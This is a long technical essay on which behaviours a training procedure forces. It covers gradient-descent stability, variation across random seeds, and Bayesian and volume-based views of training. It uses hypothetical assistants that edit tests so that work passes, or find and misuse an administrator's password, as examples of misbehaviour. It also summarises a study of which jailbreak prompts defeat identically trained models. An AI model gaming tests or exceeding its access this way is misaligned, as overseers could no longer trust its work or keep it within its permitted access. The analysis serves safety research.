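In the red-door mazes, an object scores a for being a door plus b for being red. If a red door should score 1 and the loss is ½(a + b − 1)², every pair of weights that adds up to 1 has zero loss, including (1, 0), which favours doors, and (0, 1), which favours red things. The slope of the loss is a + b − 1 for both weights, so each step of gradient descent changes them by the same amount, and a − b keeps its starting value. A run from (0, 0) therefore ends at (½, ½), the zero-loss pair with the smallest sum of squares.

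The same argument works for any linear model with squared error and more weights than examples. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the part of the weights at right angles to every input never changes. As Vardi explains, training therefore ends at the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point. If it starts from zero, that is the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Ridge regression approaches the same solution as its penalty shrinks towards zero, but here training reaches it without a penalty.

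If (0, 0) is the only permitted start, every finished run gives a blue door and a red object that is not a door the same score, ½, although the objective permits many other scores. But the result depends entirely on the start. A run from (1, −1) ends at (1.5, −0.5) and sends the agent to the blue door, while a run from (−1, 1) ends at (−0.5, 1.5) and sends it to the red object. A run that starts at a zero-loss pair stays there, so if runs may start anywhere, training can produce every optimal model, and counting only the models it can produce excludes none of them.

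Developers start neural networks from random weights because, if all the weights started at zero, the hidden units would never become different from one another. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a simple case, a network whose first layer is random and fixed and whose second layer starts at zero. For each random first layer, training picks one smallest-norm solution. In the limit of many units and many examples, two such networks have the same average error, but their predictions differ almost as much as that error allows. For any one network, some small constant shift of the inputs roughly triples its error but hardly affects another network trained the same way.

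### Which minima a step size allows

The step size η is the number by which gradient descent multiplies the gradient before subtracting it from the weights. It limits where a run can settle. Take a single weight w with loss ½s(w − w*)², where s is the curvature. The gradient is s(w − w*), so after one step

new distance from w* = (1 − ηs) × old distance.

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηs lies between −1 and 1, which means s < 2/η. At η = 0.1 the threshold is 20. With s = 15 the factor is −0.5, so each step moves the weight to the other side of the minimum and halves its distance. With s = 20 the weight jumps back and forth at the same distance forever. With s = 25 the factor is −1.5, and after ten steps the weight is 58 times as far from the minimum as it started. A run that landed exactly on the minimum with s = 25 would stay there, since the gradient is zero, but any small disturbance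 would drive it away.

With many weights, the condition must hold in every direction, so gradient descent can settle only at minima where the largest curvature, called the sharpness, is at most 2/η.

This limits a model's behaviour as well as its weights, because some functions can't be written with flat weights. Suppose a model's output is the product uv of two weights and the right answer is c, with loss ½(uv − c)². At any minimum uv = c, and the sharpness is u² + v², which is at least 2|c|. For c = 1 and step size η = 0.1, the weights (10, 0.1) are too sharp, at about 100, but (1, 1) gives the same output with a sharpness of 2. For c = 15, every minimum has a sharpness of at least 30, so gradient descent with this step size can't settle at any of them, although each has zero loss.

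Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry proved a much richer version in 2021, which Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, restate and extend. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network with one input and one hidden layer of these units draws a line made of straight pieces. Suppose it fits the training data exactly under squared error, and its slope changes by c_i at the point x_i. If gradient descent can settle there, then

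sum of |c_i| × g(x_i) ≤ 1/η − 1/2.

The weighting g depends only on the training inputs. It is largest around the middle of the data and falls to zero at the ends. The right-hand side is 9.5 at η = 0.1 and 1.5 at η = 0.5, so larger step sizes force smoother functions, especially where the data are dense.

Nacson and colleagues prove the same inequality for networks with several inputs, where the output bends along lines or planes instead of at points. They also show that the theorem completely rules out a pyramid-shaped function, equal to 1 at the centre and falling in straight slopes to zero, for networks with one hidden layer. Such a network can approximate the pyramid as closely as you like, given enough units. But if the pyramid lies well inside the region the data cover, and there are at least two inputs, these approximations become too sharp for gradient descent to settle at, whatever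 the fixed step size. A network with two hidden layers can represent the pyramid exactly, and in their demonstration gradient descent settled on it. The data and the loss are the same in both cases, so whether training can reach the pyramid depends on the architecture.

The limit also held in their experiments. They fitted a network with 40 hidden units to 100 random points with 20 inputs each, using many step sizes η, and the final sharpness lay almost exactly on the line 2/η. They then trained another network on 512 handwritten zeros and ones. Larger steps led to flatter minima, smoother functions and better accuracy on new digits.

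The set of models that training can produce also depends on the optimizer. In *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Wu and Su (2023) studied stochastic gradient descent that uses one random example at each step. For models that fit the data exactly, they proved that it can be stable only where the curvatures in all directions add up to at most 2/η. Ordinary gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step, requires only that the largest curvature be at most 2/η. At η = 0.1, this limit is 20. A minimum with a curvature of 1 in each of 1,000 directions is therefore stable for ordinary gradient descent, but not for the stochastic version, because the curvatures add up to 1,000. They also show that, in one family of linear models, the stochastic version's stable solutions must do well on new data, while those of ordinary gradient descent may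 not.

### Limits of the step-size results

Settling at a flat minimum gives only a weak guarantee about error on new data when a network has many input variables. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, dropped the assumption that the network fits its training data exactly. They proved that, with enough data, stable solutions do about as well on new data as on the training data. But in the worst case, the error falls no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where n is the number of examples and d > 1 is the number of input variables. Cutting this bound to a tenth takes 100 times as much data with 3 input variables and 10 billion times as much with 19. An explicit penalty on the weights avoids this problem.

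A unit that switches on for very few training inputs adds little to the curvature, so its weights can be very large and the solution still counts as flat. In the inequality of Nacson and colleagues, g includes the square of the share of training inputs that switch the unit on. A unit active on one input in a thousand can therefore be about 250,000 times as strong as a unit active on half of them, other things being equal. If no training input switches a unit on, g = 0 and the step size doesn't limit the unit at all. Liang and colleagues saw such units in simulations. In one, gradient descent with a large step size ended with a mean squared error of about 1.1, compared with 0.055 with a penalty on the weights. The step size therefore limits a shallow network's behaviour on common inputs but barely limits it on rare ones.

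A run that starts near a slightly too sharp minimum can still converge, although the derivation with one weight suggests that it will blow up. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) proves this for losses that depend on the product of two weights, as in the example above. The product jumps from one side of its best value to the other, and every two jumps reduce u² + v² a little. The run moves towards flatter weights until the sharpness is just below 2/η, and then converges. The proof needs a condition on the shape of the loss at its minimum, which cross-entropy with two classes can meet. In this case the step size determines which weights the run ends with but doesn't affect the final output, because the sharper and flatter minima give the same output.

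For classifiers on separable data, any fixed step size eventually falls within the limit because, as Gan notes, the sharpness shrinks towards zero as the weights grow. Developers tend to lower the step size late in a run, which loosens the limit, and a run that stops early may not have converged. Factors other than sharpness also affect which minima training finds. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) analysed two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate another such network. They found that adding units beyond the necessary number makes the best solutions easier to reach and the bad ones less likely to trap a run.

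These results show what a training procedure forces from almost every starting point. But the forced behaviours are things like "bends gently where the data are dense", and I know of no similar theorem about behaviours like editing tests.

### Almost any model could appear

The word "can" in "every model that training can produce" causes a worse problem. Developers usually draw the initial weights from a bell curve or a similar distribution, which gives every region of weights some probability, however small. A run can therefore start right next to a terrible model that happens to fit the training data, and if that model is at a flat enough minimum, the run will stay there. So the set of models that training can produce includes that model and nearly every other model at which training could settle.

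Training on rewards adds a second source of chance, because the model samples its own attempts. The assistant described earlier works honestly 40% of the time, edits the tests 1% of the time and fails the other 59%. Suppose the company trains it by comparing a group of eight attempts at each problem. At the starting rates, about one group in 12 million will consist of four edits and four failures, and the update from that group will strengthen editing and nothing else. It is extremely unlikely that the first hundred groups in a run will all look like this, but the probability isn't zero, so training can produce whatever assistant comes out of such a run.

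Taken literally, the reachable set of a noisy procedure includes almost every model, so almost no behaviour is forced. A computer draws its random numbers from one of finitely many seeds, but 32-bit seeds still allow more than 4 billion runs for each configuration, too many for anyone to check. Permitting only one seed leaves very few models in the set, but we can learn what they do only by running the procedure, and then we are observing a model we already have, not predicting its behaviour. It is more sensible to leave out models that training would produce only by a freak accident, but identifying them requires probabilities, and therefore a different definition.

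Training can also reach a bad solution without luck if somebody chooses the starting point. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from a standard model with two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the average time D for which they stay infectious. Early on, the number of cases grows at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 days and β = 0.6 with D = 2 days both give growth of 0.1 a day and fit the early cases equally well. But the first pair of values leads to a peak with about 15% of the population infected, and the second to a peak with 1.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

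Fine-tuning starts from a chosen model that has already been trained. If that model misbehaves only in situations that fine-tuning never covers, the new loss does little to correct the misbehaviour. More generally, a model that avoids a rewarded behaviour can keep training from reaching its optimum.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

Nobody can derive the set of models that training a large network can produce, so researchers sample from it by repeating a run with different seeds. If two of the resulting models score equally well and only one shows a behaviour, the training procedure forces neither the behaviour nor its absence.

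D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the usual kind. In 2020 they showed, across computer vision, medicine and language, that such models can behave very differently on other data. In one experiment they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test images the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On brightened images the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the seed mattered far more for some changes than for others. A model's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on altered ones.

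These failures differ from those usually blamed on bad training data. If the data had rewarded a wrong rule, all 50 models should have learned it and failed in the same way. Instead, the data fit more than one rule, and the random seed determined which one each model learned.

The effect also appears on common inputs, such as sentences about professions. D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. But the correlation between each model's tendency to link professions with "he" or "she" and the real share of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The fine-tuning score hardly depended on whether a model used the stereotype.

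Later studies repeated the pretraining of language models like today's on a small scale. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 runs, ten with different random seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy and the timing of the main stages of learning were very similar across seeds. However, in two of the ten runs at the largest size, the loss jumped during training and accuracy suffered.

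Agreement on individual questions was only moderate. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. κ settled at about 0.5 after some 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps. On questions with four equally popular answers, that means two models give the same answer about 62% of the time.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used KL divergence to compare the next-token predictions of five seeds of each model size from the same collection. The predictions converged until about step 256, while the models were learning how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they diverged sharply as the models began to use context, even though the loss kept falling at every size. After that, the larger models slowly converged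 again, but the smallest hardly did.

The average hides a difference between common and rare tokens. Models trained from different seeds ended up close to one another on common tokens, but further apart than before training on rare ones. That comparison is a little unfair, since untrained models all give nearly equal probability to every token and so start out with similar predictions. Still, it shows that, as the arithmetic of near-optimal sets would suggest, a falling loss need not bring models together on rare cases.

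Fine-tuning shows a similar range. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned one pretrained model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. When judging whether a film review was positive, the models were right 95.7% of the time, and any two agreed on about 98% of the reviews. Two models with that error rate could have disagreed on up to 8.5% of the reviews, so the models mostly made the same mistakes. On a small cause-and-effect task, they were right 73% of the time, and any two agreed on only 68% of the items.

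*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, September 2026) examines models that are both near-optimal and reachable by training. They trained 80 pools of 100 networks on five data sets. In some pools only the initial weights varied, in others only the order of the data or only the random switching-off of units during training, and in the rest all three. From each pool they kept the models whose test accuracy was within a small tolerance of the best. As they point out, such a set contains only near-optimal models that these procedures can reach, so nobody can dismiss the disagreements within it as coming from models that no one would obtain.

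On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the networks were about 86% accurate, with a standard deviation of under half a point, but at least two of these near-equal models chose different classes for up to about half of the test images. On pictures of clothing, where accuracy was 93%, that share was usually below 20%. Both shares measure ambiguity, not the disagreement between two typical models.

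A larger set of good models didn't always mean more disagreement. On the non-image data sets, changing only the initial weights usually left fewer models within the tolerance than changing only the data order, but those models disagreed more. The result of sampling the reachable set by varying one source of randomness therefore depends on which source is varied.

### The same safety training, different failures

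*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) reports the experiment closest to a safety claim. It tested whether models with the same data and the same safety training fail on the same prompts. The researchers pretrained three models on each of 25 text collections, then made two versions of each model with identical safety training, for a total of 150 models with 1 billion weights each. Every model answered 3,212 prompts designed to get past its refusals, 20 times each. For every pair of models, the researchers correlated the prompts' success rates, correcting for the noise of having only 20 answers per prompt.

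| What two models share | Average correlation between their failures |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with a new seed for safety training | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, with a new pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

Repeating the pretraining changed which prompts worked far more than repeating the safety training did, and also replacing the data added little. The ordering was the same for all 25 collections. Chang and colleagues also tested smaller models, of 150 and 300 million weights, on one collection, and a new pretraining run again had the larger effect. Each model's pattern of failures was distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run out of 75 without error.

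Fixing the seed barely raised the correlation. When Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with the same initial weights and data order, the correlation was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on that collection. Tiny differences in how processors carry out the arithmetic are apparently enough to make long runs diverge. So even the same procedure with the same seed can produce models that fail on different prompts.

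Other results were much more regular. All the models tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests and give way to the strongest attempts. A model's data accounted for about half of the variation in the average failure rate, the pretraining run for about a third, and the seed of the safety training for the rest. The absolute rates are uncertain, since the average was 53% according to the automatic judge but 28% after the researchers' audit. But the judge's mistakes don't explain the difference between runs, which also appeared in 1,200 answers that two of the researchers labelled by hand.

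I think these studies fit together well. Training directly optimizes average performance, so runs unsurprisingly tend to agree on it. They disagree where the difference barely affects the objective, either because the case is rare, as with unusual tokens, or because nobody scored it, as with stereotypes about professions. The claim that this procedure produces models that refuse plain requests has decent support within this family of models, but the claim that it produces models that refuse a particular prompt often fails at the next run.

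### What a few runs leave open

The support is weaker than a row of identical results suggests. If a share p of all runs lack a behaviour, the chance that n independent runs all show it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that n unanimous runs leave plausible:

| Unanimous runs | A study with that many | Share of runs that could still lack the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Chang and colleagues, for each data collection | 63% |
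| 5 | Fehlauer and colleagues, for each size | 45% |
| 10 | van der Wal and colleagues, for each size | 26% |
| 50 | D'Amour and colleagues, image classifiers | 5.8% |
| 100 | Apicella and colleagues, for each pool | 3.0% |

Showing that the share is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs. Smaller samples can easily miss faulty runs. Two of the ten largest PolyPythias models were faulty, and a random sample of three of those ten would have had a 47% chance of including neither.

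More seeds wouldn't remove every doubt, because a random seed is very unlikely to produce a starting point that somebody could choose deliberately. Repeating pretraining also takes a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models of 7 billion weights, at about 15,000 processor-hours each, and today's leading models are far larger. A developer with enough compute for only one pretraining run can still repeat the later stages, which need less. That would have been informative for BERT models on ordinary language tasks, where earlier work found that a new fine-tuning seed changed predictions more than a new pretraining seed did. Chang and colleagues found the reverse for refusals, so a developer who repeated only the safety training would see nearly identical failures each time and could easily conclude that the procedure forces them.

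## What is forced if models are weighted by how likely training is to produce them?

A freak run that rewards nothing but test editing counts in full against a claim about every model that training can produce. Weighting models by probability lets it count for as little as it should. The output distribution of training gives each model the probability that a stated procedure, run with random seeds, ends there. A behaviour B is then implied at level 1 − δ if

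P(a run produces a model that shows B) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the risk one is willing to accept.

This probability is measured over training runs, not over tasks. Suppose 5% of runs produce an assistant that edits tests whenever it can, and the rest produce one that never does. A company that trains once and gives every customer the same assistant has a 5% chance of shipping one that edits tests for all of them. If every run instead produced an assistant that edits tests on 5% of tasks, the average rate of editing would be the same, but the company would know in advance how often its assistant would edit tests.

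Probabilistic claims also get weaker when combined, unlike claims that hold for every model in a set. If each of a hundred behaviours appears in 99% of training runs and the exceptions are independent, only about 37% of runs produce a model that shows all hundred.

Repeating a training run with new random seeds samples directly from the distribution of models that training produces, but training a large model many times is too expensive. Theorists therefore calculate with a different distribution that they hope is similar, and their results apply to real training only as far as the two match.

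### Guessing instead of training

To reason about how likely training is to produce each model, researchers usually replace training with guessing. This procedure would draw all the weights at random from the distribution that developers use for initial weights, check whether the model fits the training data, and repeat until one does. It would take impossibly long for a real network, but the probability of each outcome is easy to write down. The prior is the probability of drawing each model before seeing any data. Restricting it to the models that fit and scaling it up to total 1 gives the probability of each outcome, called the Bayesian posterior.

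A softer version doesn't require a perfect fit:

posterior(w) is proportional to prior(w) × exp(−nL(w)),

where w is a setting of the weights, n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss on them. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, exp(−nL) is the probability it gives to all n right answers together. Small differences in L matter a lot when n is large. With 10,000 examples, lowering the average loss by 0.001 multiplies a model's posterior probability by e^10, or about 22,000.

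Among models with equal loss, only the prior determines which are more likely, and it can strongly favour some behaviours because many weight settings can give the same function. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. Each of its three weights is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Three of the eight settings always answer no. The other five give five different rules, such as "yes only if both inputs are 1". No setting gives any of the remaining 10 of the 16 possible rules.

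Suppose it is trained on a single example, where both inputs are 0 and the right answer is "no". Four settings fit this example. Three of them always answer "no", and the fourth answers "yes" when both inputs are 1. That case never came up in training, so the objective permits either answer to it, but the posterior gives "no" a 75% probability.

### Random networks favour simple functions

In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis did the same count for a larger network by sampling. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. These inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38. They sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

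The frequencies closely followed a curve on which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r × ln 2^128). If all functions were equally likely, none would be expected to turn up twice. On this curve, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the probabilities of all the functions span about 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of ten billion can reveal only the top ten or so of those orders, so the rest is extrapolated from the curve.

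The common functions were simple, in the sense that a compression program could shorten their list of 128 answers a lot. This simplicity bias agrees with a bound from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the approximate length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the network. If a = 1, ten extra bits of description lower the ceiling about a thousandfold. The bound doesn't prove that a network is biased, and a simple function can still be rare.

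The bias also depends on the architecture. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces it largely to the activation function, which turns a unit's weighted input into its output, and notes that researchers settled on today's activation functions by trial and error, mostly on vision tasks. Penalizing large weights may also favor simple functions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimizing the size of the weights already amounts to a strong preference for functions with short descriptions.

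Valle Pérez and colleagues extended their argument from random networks to trained ones by assuming that stochastic gradient descent samples almost uniformly from the weight settings with zero training error, an assumption they described as informal.

### How closely training matched the posterior

Two years later, the same Oxford group tested it in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). They trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each experiment, stopping each run the first time the network got every training example right. In the main experiment, the networks learned from 10,000 images whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The researchers then recorded each network's labels for 100 test images and treated networks with the same 100 labels as the same function. There are about 10^30 possible ways to label those images.

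For the posterior, they used a Gaussian process, which describes random networks with infinitely wide layers and can be sampled directly. They drew a million samples from it and compared them with the results of a million training runs.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for each of these functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although an average function has a probability of only 10^−30. Mingard and colleagues found similar, sometimes looser, agreement for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of gradient descent.

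The agreement was much worse when they randomized 20% of the training labels:

| Training labels | Share of posterior draws on functions that both methods found | Share of training runs on those functions | Average test error, posterior | Average test error, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99.96% | 97.7% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20% randomized | 99.3% | 24.3% | 5.8% | 13.4% |

With randomized labels, three quarters of the training runs ended at functions that never appeared among the posterior draws. Even with correct labels, 2.3% of the runs ended at such functions. A 2.3% discrepancy is small when explaining why networks work on new data, but too large to support a claim that 99% of runs produce a safe model.

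Training settings caused smaller differences. With the Adam optimizer, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.1% to 2.7%. The posterior doesn't depend on batch size, so it can't predict this increase.

Mingard and colleagues give an informal explanation of the agreement, based on volume. A function's posterior probability reflects the volume of weight settings that produce it, while its probability under training reflects the volume of starting points from which training reaches it. If the volume of weight settings varies by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions, the volume of starting points probably varies with it, and the optimizer's biases are too weak to change the ranking. Random labels make the differences in volume smaller, which would explain why the agreement failed in that case. By the same reasoning, the posterior is a poor guide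 to which of two behaviours training will produce when their volumes are similar.

### Newer comparisons

The volume hypothesis holds that volume explains the success of neural networks, but tests of it have disagreed. Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that random networks that fit up to 32 examples did worse on new data than trained ones, according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used far more data and estimated volumes with methods from molecular simulation. They found that the low-loss networks that took up the most volume generally did as well as trained ones or better, though this was less clear in wide networks.

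Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data made the difference. They studied networks in which every weight is +1 or −1. The smallest had 75,958 weights, which gives 2^75,958 possible settings, too many to count. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. Each visit to a pair of training and test accuracies adds a penalty that makes the walk less likely to return to that pair. Once the walk visits all pairs about equally often, the total penalty on each pair shows how many networks have those accuracies.

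This gave them the typical test accuracy of a random network that fits all its training data. For the smallest network, they compared it with the accuracy after gradient descent:

| Data set | Training examples | Random networks that fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
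| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap shrank with more data in most comparisons, but at 600 examples it was still 5 to 14 points across all networks and optimizers. The longest calculation took 645 hours, so nobody can simply extend the method to realistic data sets. The comparisons also cover only accuracy, not other behaviour.

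In one setting, the posterior provably generalizes worse than training when the networks are wide. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements by multiplying several weight matrices together. The true table is low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all its entries. One can sample from the posterior by guessing weights until they fit the measurements. As the layers get wider, this becomes no better than guessing once and ignoring the measurements. The entries of a product of very wide random matrices are almost independent, so fitting some of them gives almost no information about the rest. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small starting weights does well on this problem. But the paper also proves that guessing until the weights fit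 becomes perfect as networks with a suitably scaled prior get deeper, so whether the posterior is a good stand-in for training depends on the shape of the network.

### The volume around one trained network

Researchers can also start from a trained network and estimate how much of weight space behaves like it. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measured how far they could move the weights in a straight line before the network's predictions changed noticeably. They used many such distances to estimate the chance that random initial weights would land in the region where the predictions stay nearly the same. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated a chance of one in 10^360,000,000.

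Such estimates are very unreliable. The volume depends on the average of r^N, where r is the distance to the edge in a random direction and N is the number of weights. With 31 million weights, a direction in which the edge is 1% further away counts about 10^134,000 times as much. A sample of a thousand directions will almost certainly miss the ones that contribute most to the average, and Scherlis and Belrose say the simple estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improved it by sampling flat directions more often, but they don't know how close the improved estimate is to the true volume.

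Comparisons between networks may still be informative if the differences are large enough. Scherlis and Belrose used the method from Goldstein's group to spoil an image classifier, rewarding it for errors on held-out examples, and found that its estimated volume was smaller than a normal network's. They hope such estimates could one day help detect backdoors or scheming.

A large volume doesn't mean that a network is good, though. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) took networks trained on a large data set and measured their volume using only a small part of the data. These networks also fit the small part, and they did much better on new examples than networks trained on that part alone. But for digits and photographs, they took up far less volume. If volume guides training, this explains why training on small data sets doesn't produce networks that do as well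 on new examples.

In two other tasks, sorting points on a spiral and modular arithmetic, the network that training found had less volume around it than its rivals did. Fan and colleagues reply that many small regions with similar behaviour could add up to a large volume. That is reasonable, but it means that estimating how likely a behaviour is requires the total volume of all the networks that show it, not just the volume around one of them.

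### Trading accuracy for simplicity

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a formula for comparing regions of weight space when there is a lot of data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply it to AI alignment. For a region around a good solution, define

cost = nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss at that solution, n is the number of examples and log is the natural logarithm. Physicists call such a cost a free energy. The region's posterior probability is roughly proportional to e^(−cost), so a region whose cost is lower by 10 is about 22,000 times as probable.

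The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is. The volume of weights whose loss is within c of the minimum shrinks in proportion to c^λ as c goes to zero. With one weight and loss w², these weights lie within √c of the minimum, so λ = ½. With loss w⁴, the minimum is flatter and λ = ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. If there are N weights and the loss grows quadratically in every direction from the minimum, λ = N/2.

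The λ log n term follows from this volume. An excess loss of c multiplies the posterior by e^(−nc), so only weights with an excess loss up to about 1/n contribute much. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of n^(−λ) is λ log n.

Now compare an accurate but complex solution, with excess loss 0 and λ = 50, with a simpler one that has an excess loss of 0.001 and λ = 10:

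| Examples n | Cost of the accurate solution | Cost of the simple solution | Region with more probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 461 | 102 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 576 | 215 | Simple |
| 500,000 | 656 | 631 | Simple |
| 527,000 | 659 | 659 | Neither |
| 550,000 | 661 | 682 | Accurate |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | 1,138 | Accurate |

The simple solution is more likely as long as 0.001n is less than 40 log n, which holds up to roughly 530,000 examples. The odds reverse abruptly, from about 65 billion to one for the simple solution at 500,000 examples to nearly two billion to one against it at 550,000. The formula leaves out smaller terms, but even if they changed the difference between 0.001n and 40 log n by 20, the crossover would move by only about 22,000 examples.

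The crossover comes much later if the simple solution fails only on rare inputs. Suppose the simple solution is an assistant that finds an administrator's password in one session in a million and misuses it each time, for a loss of 1. Its average excess loss is then one millionth, and with the same values of λ it stays more probable up to about 820 million sessions.

Nobody yet knows how to get trustworthy values of λ for such a comparison. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) estimates λ at 32 to 76 for three small language models with between 1 and 33 million weights. Scherlis and Belrose measured changes in a network's predictions instead of its loss, and found that volume shrank about as fast as it would if every weight mattered, which corresponds to a λ of about 15 million for Pythia 31M. They suspect that their choice of measure or their prior explains the difference.

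### Simple and unsafe

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that the formula points to a danger for alignment. Suppose developers write a constitution and thousands of pages of guidance, and only the behaviour they intend is optimal under the resulting objective. Following all the guidance may require a model to represent many special cases and fine moral distinctions. A shortcut that complies on most inputs could have a slightly higher loss and a much lower λ. With limited data, the posterior would then favour the shortcut over the intended behaviour.

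This is a gap in arguments from the optimum even if the optimizer never gets stuck. But it shows only that training could be more likely to produce an unsafe shortcut than a safe solution. No one has measured λ for a safe and an unsafe version of the same assistant, and the safe one may well be simpler. An assistant that edits tests only when it can get away with it needs a way to tell whether anyone will notice, which is unnecessary for one that never edits them.

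The argument also holds only if real training makes the same trade. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues admit that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the weights that are most probable under the posterior. In reply, they cite a 2025 experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues with small transformers, the type of network behind language models. During training, the networks first approached a simple solution that worked on new problems, then moved to a complex one that memorized the training problems. A posterior would shift the same way as n grows. But because the simple solution generalized and the complex one didn't, the experiment supports the mechanism but not the worry that simple solutions are bad.

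### Gradient descent does not sample the posterior

Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't draw from the posterior, and they show why with a bowl-shaped loss. If many runs start with weights spread equally in all directions, then after time t, gradient flow has shrunk the spread along a direction of curvature s by a factor of e^(−st). At t = 10, the spread along a direction with s = 0.01 is about 20,000 times the spread along one with s = 1. In the posterior, it would be at most 10 times as large. Adding equal noise in all directions would eventually produce the posterior, but this would take unrealistically long, and the noise in real training is stronger in steep directions.

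They defend a weaker claim, that training runs land in separate low-loss regions in proportion to the regions' volumes, even if training samples unevenly inside each one. This would be enough if all the models in a region behaved alike. But Fan and colleagues point out that performance on new data can vary a lot inside a single region of low training loss, so the weaker claim is often not enough. For future work, Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of the starting points from which training reaches a given behaviour. This would be better because that volume is almost exactly the probability in the definition.

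Hennick and De Baerdemacker offer a correction instead. They model the late stages of training as a fluid seeping through porous rock, in which some places are easier to reach than others. If the process settles down, its distribution is a distorted version of the posterior, and one can calculate the distortion from λ and how fast the weights spread. They trained many small networks on an artificial data set and grouped the solutions into clusters. Training produced solutions in one cluster more often than the posterior predicted, and the correction removed almost all of the difference. But they set one of the correction's parameters to whichever value fit best, and they say the theory doesn't fully cover optimizers like Adam or runs that never settle. Developers commonly use Adam and stop training while the loss is still falling, so the correction is least certain in the cases where they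 would need it.

Mingard and colleagues reply with an argument that doesn't depend on training having settled. In simulated evolution, a search often reaches common structures first because there are so many of them, and the same may be true of networks that stop training as soon as they fit the data. This argument suits early stopping better, but for neural networks it is still an analogy.

### Rare outcomes

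All these methods work best for common outcomes, but safety claims often concern rare ones. Mingard and colleagues could compare training with the posterior only for functions that turned up in their samples, and could only conjecture that the match holds for the rest. Using more test images to tell functions apart makes the problem worse. By their rule of thumb, doubling the number of images requires squaring the number of runs, so an experiment that took a million runs with 100 images would take a trillion with 200.

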